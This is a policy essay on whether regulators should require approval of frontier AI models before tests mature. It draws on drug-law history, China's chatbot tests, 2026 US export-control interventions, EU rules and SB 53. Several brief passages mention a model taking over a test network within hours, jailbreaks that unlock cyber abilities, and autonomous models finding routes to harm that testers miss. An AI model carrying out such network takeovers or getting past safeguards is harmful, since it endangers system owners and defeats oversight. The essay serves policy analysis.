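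With better data, a regulator can set a numerical limit on risk, as the FAA does for commercial space launches. Its rules, described in *Certified Safe*, limit expected casualties to 0.0001 per launch, or an average of one for every 10,000 launches. The limit covers debris, toxic release and blast. If a rocket has a 2% chance of failing, a failure may cause no more than 0.005 casualties on average. Engineers can estimate where the debris would fall and count the people who live there, and the operator can reduce the risk by launching over the sea.

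Suppose an AI regulator set a limit of $10 million a year in expected losses, and one group of experts estimated $3 million while another estimated $30 million. The regulator would have to decide which group to believe before it could apply the limit. The developer also cannot direct a failure away from people, as a rocket operator can by flying over empty ocean.

### Harms that nobody has listed

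Numerical models and safety cases both leave out harms that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell stress that even a known harm may have no credible probability. A regulator can still record a known harm, assess how bad it could be and require precautions, which it cannot do for a harm nobody has identified.

Goemans and colleagues try to close the gap by dividing cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, which by definition cover every possible attack. The developer tests for conventional attacks and monitors for novel ones after release. Barrett and colleagues point out that this reasoning is circular. If reviewers doubt that the monitoring would catch a novel attack, they have to assess the risk that it would not, which nobody can do for an attack no one has imagined. Barrett and colleagues suggest emphasizing resilience more, meaning the ability to limit damage whatever its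 cause.

The speed of attacks makes the problem worse. The fragment that Barrett and colleagues examined allows seven days to take a model offline. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the same AISI network in a median of about 15 hours, so such an attack could be over before the first day's monitoring report.

Regulators can also add to the list, and Salvador suggests doing so through public comment, consultation between agencies and commissioned studies. Public comments on the 2022 US chip export controls exposed several loopholes, and officials cited the comments heavily when they updated the controls a year later.

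A method that ecologists use to count animals could indicate how many threats are missing from a list. Suppose two teams list threats separately. One finds 30, the other finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists, so together they have found 36. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30 threats, or 60%. If its 24 threats are also 60% of the total, there are about 40, which leaves about four that neither team listed. This is probably an underestimate, because teams with similar training tend to miss the same things. A small overlap would still be a clear warning that the combined list was far from complete.

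The risks from the listed harms can also add up. If a regulator accepted a 1% yearly chance of disaster from each of ten separate causes, the total yearly chance could be close to 10%. Goemans and colleagues therefore include a separate claim that the combined risk is acceptable.

### Declaring the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify each one, except where publication would help attackers. Outside experts would review the justifications. If the experts found them inadequate, development would have to stop, as it would if an evaluation showed unacceptable danger.

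Barnett and Thiergart name three main assumptions for an existing model: that evaluators have considered every relevant threat, that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real-world ones, and that testers have brought out the model's abilities. They think a developer might be able to justify all three for misuse by people. Evaluators can consult specialists who know how attackers work, and can test a version of the model that has no safeguards and that ordinary users never get.

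They see no clear way to justify the same assumptions for a model that acts on its own. Such a model might find a route to harm that no human would notice, or one that does not require the skills being tested. Testers would also have to find the full extent of the model's abilities, including any that a human attacker could not bring out.

Decisions about future models require further assumptions. A developer might plan to stop training when a model shows an early warning sign, such as a simpler version of a dangerous skill. That works only if the simpler skill always appears first, and early enough for a test to catch it. Barnett and Thiergart say nobody can currently justify this assumption rigorously. Salvador's training authorisation has the same problem, because it relies on forecasts of what a model will be able to do.

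Declaring assumptions, as Barnett and Thiergart propose, takes little work compared with running the tests, and it would show a regulator where to look. Their rule that unjustified assumptions stop development is much more demanding. They accept that developers cannot yet justify many of the assumptions, so applying the rule strictly today could halt much frontier development. That strictness is defensible if a false approval could be catastrophic, but it would lead to many false refusals of models whose plausible harms are limited.

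### Objections to safety cases, and approval with conditions

The most obvious objection to safety cases is that developers write them to win approval. A developer may choose tasks that its model performs badly on, or stop looking for problems once the case seems convincing. Some experts in a survey that Barrett and colleagues cite also feared that safety cases could become a box-checking exercise without thorough outside evaluation.

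Barrett and colleagues compare the developer to a defence lawyer, whose bias does little harm if a capable prosecutor argues the other side. They want reviewers inside and outside the company to look for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the safety argument. In one missile defence project, outside reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch, partly because they did not set out to confirm that the system was safe. METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, which suggests that such reviews can work for AI too. But as in a trial where only one side can afford a good lawyer, the process could be unfair if reviewers have far fewer resources than the developer.

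Reviewers also have to compare safety cases that developers have built in different ways. Fixed requirements make it easier to treat applicants equally and to reject weak applications quickly. It therefore makes sense to combine a short list of minimum requirements for every model with a safety case for the questions the list cannot settle.

Some doubts will remain after any review, so a regulator can approve a narrower claim than the developer wanted. If the evidence does not show that a model is safe to release to the general public, it may still show that the model is safe to release to, for example, 200 vetted security companies whose use the developer monitors. The regulator could allow wider use once monitoring has tested the weakest sub-claims.

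Conditions on approval work only if each one addresses a particular doubt. In the small safety case, the doubt about sub-claim 4 is that users might get more out of the model than the testers did. The regulator could cap each user's computing budget at the level the testers used, and require a new evaluation after three months using the best tools then available. Approval would end automatically if the model's results in that evaluation were above an agreed limit. A general promise to "monitor risks" would not reduce the doubt about sub-claim 4.

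The regulator should also control withdrawal, since developers have strong incentives not to shut down their own products, as Goemans and colleagues warn. Conditions on approval do little once anyone can download a model's weights, and they cannot make up for a weak case for approval when the first failure could be catastrophic. In both situations, the evidence has to be strong enough before release.

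## Whether tests must mature before approval is required

No developer in 2026 could supply all the evidence a careful regulator would want. Some people conclude that governments should not require approval until tests can reliably separate safe models from unsafe ones. They argue that a regulator with poor tests would make arbitrary decisions, and that developers would learn to pass the tests without making their models safer. Others think that reliable tests will exist only after a regulator has the power to refuse approval. Good evaluations are slow and expensive, and a company that can sell its product without them has little reason to pay for them.

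Past regulation offers some evidence on whether giving a regulator a veto leads to better tests. It is less useful for judging how much harm the regulator's mistakes would do while the tests are poor, because that harm depends on the product.

### Drug laws and drug trials

Three landmark laws shaped US drug regulation in the twentieth century, and testers could do more each time Congress passed one.

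| Law | What a company had to show before selling a drug | What testers could do at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Nothing | Analyse ingredients and try poisons on animals |
| 1938 | That the drug was safe | Test toxicity in animals, without a settled procedure |
| 1962 | That it was safe and worked | Run randomised trials, though few companies did so routinely |

The 1906 law let officials prosecute a company for selling an impure or falsely labelled drug, but only after it had gone on sale. In 1911, the Supreme Court ruled that the ban on false labels did not cover false claims of a cure. Congress banned those claims a year later, but the government had to prove that the seller intended to defraud.

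The maker of Elixir Sulfanilamide checked the medicine's flavour, appearance and fragrance before shipping it in 1937. It had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison. An adequate test already existed, since feeding the mixture to a few animals would have revealed the danger, but the company did not use it because no law required it to. The FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

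Under the 1938 law, the FDA could refuse a drug if the company had not done "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable". Congress did not name a test, so the requirement could become stricter as methods improved. Eleven years later, FDA scientists published their first general guide to toxicity testing, written for chemicals in food.

Randomised trials developed separately from regulators' power to reject drugs. In 1948, Britain's Medical Research Council published a trial of streptomycin in 107 patients with tuberculosis. A US trial in 1954 randomly gave about 400,000 children either a polio vaccine or a placebo. Researchers ran both trials to find out whether the treatments worked, at a time when US law did not require companies to prove it.

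The thalidomide case shows that a veto can protect people even before the relevant test exists. In 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey judged that the company had not shown the sedative to be safe. She did not yet know that it caused birth defects, and the FDA had no standard test for them. But the burden of proof was on the company, so the FDA could hold the drug back because the evidence was weak. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide but few in the United States, where doctors had received it only as an experimental drug. In 1966, the FDA issued guidelines for reproductive tests that called for more than one animal species. A second species matters because thalidomide rarely causes its typical deformities in rats but does in rabbits.

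The 1962 law required "adequate and well-controlled investigations", a phrase the FDA did not define in detail until 1970. The agency also had expert panels review about 3,400 products that it had allowed onto the market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. It eventually found that more than 1,000 of them did not work. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the new law had more than halved the number of new drugs each year without improving their quality. Other economists thought the law explained only part of the fall, since fewer new drugs were appearing abroad too.

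The history of drug regulation therefore supports a limited version of each view. Scientists had invented the basic testing methods before the law required them, but the agency's veto turned those methods into routine requirements and led the agency to standardise them.

### When a mistake cannot be undone

Drug regulators learned from disasters that were terrible but limited. Semafor compares frontier AI with 1920s aviation, which became safe only after decades of new rules and better engineering. It adds that if the worst fears about losing control of AI are right, this is the first technology that people cannot safely learn about through failure.

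The first AI failure could be irreversible, which strengthens the case for an early veto. It also makes the veto less likely to produce good tests in time. Drug testing improved partly by correcting mistakes that had already hurt people, and regulators may not be able to learn from an irreversible AI failure in the same way.

A regulator can use the approval rule from earlier to decide when to wait for a better test. Again, let p be the probability that a model is unsafe, B the benefit of a safe release and H the harm of an unsafe one. Suppose a perfect test will be ready in a few months and waiting for it would reduce the benefit by d. Releasing the model now has an expected value of (1 − p) × B − p × H, and waiting has an expected value of (1 − p) × (B − d). Waiting is better if p × H is greater than (1 − p) × d.

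If waiting would lose a fifth of the benefit B, and the harm H is ten times B, the regulator should wait whenever the model has more than about a 2% chance of being unsafe. But if the developer could withdraw a faulty model early enough to limit the harm to a tenth of B, waiting would make sense only if that chance were above 67%. Governments could therefore let developers release models while tests for correctable harms such as fraud improve, and still hold back a model that might enable a mass-casualty attack.

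The calculation assumes that someone is developing the better test. If nobody is, the delay never ends, d grows until it equals B, and the rule becomes the ordinary rule for refusing a product outright. A regulator that holds back models until the test is ready therefore also has to fund or require its development.

AI differs from drugs in two other ways. The 1938 and 1962 drug laws were 24 years apart, and AI developers would release many generations of models in that time. Universities and hospitals did much of the science behind drug trials, and could often get the drugs on their own. Outsiders can study an unreleased frontier model only if its developer gives them access, so a regulator's power to demand access could do more for the science of AI testing than it did for drug trials.

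### China's registration tests

China began requiring approval before it had published a detailed test. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The first approved chatbots, including Baidu's Ernie Bot, opened to the public at the end of that month. A standards committee issued detailed requirements in February 2024. Companies had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025, and a national standard with largely the same tests as the 2024 requirements took effect that November.

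The company has to write sets of questions, test its model on a sample from each, and meet these pass marks:

| Questions | Minimum number written | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| That the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| That the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

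The 31 risks fall into five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and inaccuracy in services where accuracy matters most. Staff must also check at least 4,000 samples of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. The company can do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. It then submits the results to the provincial regulator, whose officials can test the service too.

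The standard has some of the features an approval test needs. Its pass marks are public, and its limit on refusing legitimate questions stops a company from passing with a model that refuses nearly everything.

But the pass marks are for average performance, which is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could get from the model. A company that writes its own questions can also test the model repeatedly. Suppose a model refuses 93% of the questions it should refuse. It would have about a 10% chance of reaching the 95% pass mark on a random sample of 300 questions from a large set. If the company drew ten such samples and submitted the best result, the model would pass about two times in three.

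More importantly, none of the 31 risks is a dangerous capability, such as the ability to carry out a cyberattack or help make a biological weapon. The tests also do not examine what a model does when it works as an agent. China's veto led companies to build and run tests, but it has mostly improved their ability to measure and control what chatbots say. A regulator that wants better measurement of catastrophic risks has to ask for it specifically.

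### The US interventions of 2026

Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, starts with testing by giving agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for sharing models. Under the text in the Federal Register, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), President Trump delayed signing an earlier draft with a 90-day limit after critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, objected.

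The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order relies on existing budgets and does not define the "covered frontier models" it applies to. Dangerous models could go unreviewed if developers decline to take part, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks.

The government did not wait for the benchmark before intervening. It restricted models from two companies within a month of the order.

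| Date | Decision | Test evidence known to be behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Export controls force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Amazon's report of a jailbreak |
| 26 June | Some US organisations regain Mythos 5 | None known |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies at the government's request | OpenAI's own tests, which rated the model below Critical |
| 30 June | The controls on both Anthropic models end | Government tests of the old and new safeguards |
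| 7 July | OpenAI announces GPT-5.6's general release | Government tests |

According to a source close to Anthropic in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company had told the government several times that it would release Fable 5 on 9 June, and the government had not objected. Two days after the release, Amazon called officials about its jailbreak, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. By Friday night, users had lost access to the model.

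Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to it. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and should have fixed the problem or paused access. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes the jailbreak as opening up the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, which Anthropic denies. Without a published evaluation, outsiders cannot check either account.

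The evidence for lifting the controls is better, but it makes the decision to impose them harder to explain. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were that strong, the same tests could have been an argument against the withdrawal. *Trump administration lifts export bans on Claude Mythos 5 Fable 5* reports that the official reason for lifting the controls was an evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger of the models reaching foreign adversaries. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to the Miami Herald.

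Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to limit the launch, citing security concerns. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had pre-emptively asked an American company to restrict a model's launch. By then, OpenAI had been showing officials the model for about a month.

OpenAI's tests gave some reason for caution but were inconclusive. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and produced parts of an exploit, but not a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI had also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a standard AI chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

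CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July reports that a source called the outcome a "green light", while a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made many changes during the talks but did not say what they were, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). It is therefore unclear whether the tests revealed a problem that OpenAI fixed or the model passed as it was.

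Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that companies at an August presentation of the unpublished framework could not scan or photograph it. The framework contained no process for reporting incidents publicly. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted on 13 October that it was still unpublished. By then OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach the company's highest level of cyber risk.

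The White House has since turned to outside audits. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord calling for internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before those standards are ready.

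In June 2026, the US government showed that it could force a model off the market, but it had not required particular tests or said what results would be acceptable. The interventions produced more testing and a new classifier for Fable 5, but they gave other developers little idea what to measure. They are therefore weak evidence that a veto alone will improve testing methods.

### Europe's powers and postponed duties

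The European Union regulates frontier models without requiring approval before release. Developers must notify the European Commission when a model meets the threshold for systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and order developers to reduce serious risks. It can also restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

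These powers took effect without a finished set of testing standards. The AI Act sets general duties, and the voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet them. A developer can use other methods if it can show they are adequate. This resembles the 1938 drug law, which required adequate tests without listing them. Unlike the drug regulator, however, the Commission can step in only once a model is on the market.

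The EU postponed its duties on high-risk AI systems. For uses such as hiring and credit, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it gave late standards as a main reason, saying they would make the law harder to apply and raise companies' costs. It also cited late guidance and member states' slowness in setting up national authorities. Under the proposal, the duties would have started after the Commission confirmed that the supporting standards and guidance were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. The adopted law has fixed dates instead. The heads of more than 40 European companies had already asked for a two-year pause in July 2025.

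The standards were late despite a legal deadline, and those who want tests to mature first can cite this. But the people writing the standards faced no penalty for lateness, and companies that disliked the duties stood to gain from a delay. Under drug-style approval, a company cannot sell its product until it has done the required tests. Fixed dates are better than waiting for the standards to be ready, because industry supplies many of the experts who write them and would have a reason to go slowly if it could delay the duties that way.

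### Objections to pre-approval

Castro rejects the comparison with drugs in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. He argues that AI models are information products, more like software or speech, which Americans do not have to submit for approval. The comparison with speech is a strong objection to China's system, in which officials judge a chatbot's political answers, but a much weaker objection to testing whether a model can break into a company's network.

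Castro also warns of delay, citing safety reviews of new aircraft that take five to nine years. The US interventions were far shorter. GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its limited release, and Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. A formal process could be slower, though; Congress tripled the FDA's review period in 1962. A statutory deadline would limit the delay but could force officials to decide before the most informative tests were finished.

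His point about foreign competition is harder to answer. An American approval requirement would not stop a foreign company from publishing a capable model's weights, so US developers might bear the costs while criminals used other models. If only American models have the most dangerous ability for a few months, approval could still give defenders that time to repair the flaws the models find, but the benefit shrinks as foreign models catch up.

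As an alternative, Castro would give CAISI more money to test models in partnership with developers, and would put more effort into fixing insecure software. Both would be useful whether or not approval is required. But voluntary testing does not settle what happens when a model does badly. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing before Fable 5's release, but this did not prevent the dispute over whether one jailbreak justified a withdrawal.

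### Licensing without a licence

Critics of different political leanings describe the American system as licensing in practice. *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) argues that even the administration does not seem to know which standards a company would have to meet.

 

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the use of export controls against Anthropic is an implicit threat to every other developer. It acknowledges that the action may have been legitimate, but warns that a president could secretly favour friendly companies or demand changes to models' outputs.

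The White House replies that participation is voluntary and that companies decide when to release their models. The executive order's disclaimer supports that legally. In practice, two weeks after the government forced a competitor's models off the market, OpenAI accepted a limit it disliked. An administration official also told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration.

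Londoño (2026) argues in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that the informal system may be worse than an "FDA for AI". Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes FDA-style approval of AI but says that a process created by Congress would at least have to give public reasons and allow appeals. This criticism of the procedure is persuasive, but a statute would not by itself supply the missing technical standard. In 1962, Congress could require well-controlled investigations because researchers already knew how to run them. For AI, Congress could follow the 1938 law more closely by putting the burden of proof on the developer and requiring the best methods available.

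Some secrecy may be necessary, since a published cyber benchmark could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. De Mooy suggests copying export controls on encryption, under which the government published the key lengths that triggered a review but kept its assessment methods secret. She would also require written reasons, a right of appeal and yearly statistics on reviews.

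De Mooy's proposal to allow a model's release by default when the review period ends is riskier. The 1938 drug law worked that way, and Kelsey could hold back thalidomide only by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period. Congress ended the default in 1962. Release by default may suit models with limited risks, but a regulator that hasn't finished testing a model for a possibly catastrophic ability should be able to extend the review if it gives its reasons.

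### Gathering evidence first

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their approach to managing catastrophic risks, report on new models, and notify the state of serious incidents. It also protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require approval or an outside audit.

*Trust but Verify* presents SB 53 as an answer to an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in ineffective rules if they act too early and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The law lets developers design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies a role in checking it. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. SB 53's flexibility is valuable when tests become unreliable as quickly as SWE-bench Verified did, since a law that had named that benchmark would soon have required developers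 to report a misleading score.

But disclosure alone has a poor record of producing new tests. The 1906 drug law required labels to declare certain dangerous ingredients, but it did not make safety testing routine in the next 32 years. SB 53 requires much more, including information about a developer's assessments and incidents. Developers still choose most of what they measure, and METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports found important weaknesses that ordinary readers could not have detected.

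Supporters of SB 53 can reply that disclosure is only a first step. *Trust but Verify* itself says that the law should not be the final step, and that many governments will want confidence in a model's testing before they allow its deployment. The executive order could also be a first step. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that the order's benchmark provides a framework for a mandatory regime, even though the order rules one out. Senator Mark Warner has introduced a bill to establish tests of frontier models before deployment, according to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*.

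A legislature can require approval before tests mature for some risks and after they mature for others. Cyber tests can already show that a model has a dangerous ability, so a regulator could require them now and hold back any model that shows such an ability until its developer has shown that the safeguards work. For harms that nobody can yet measure well but that developers can correct after release, disclosure and incident reports would provide evidence for a later test. If a harm is both hard to measure and irreversible, waiting for evidence from actual use could mean waiting until a catastrophe has happened. The legislature would then have to let the regulator refuse a model on incomplete evidence, as the FDA's Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide, and accept that some of the refused models would have been safe.
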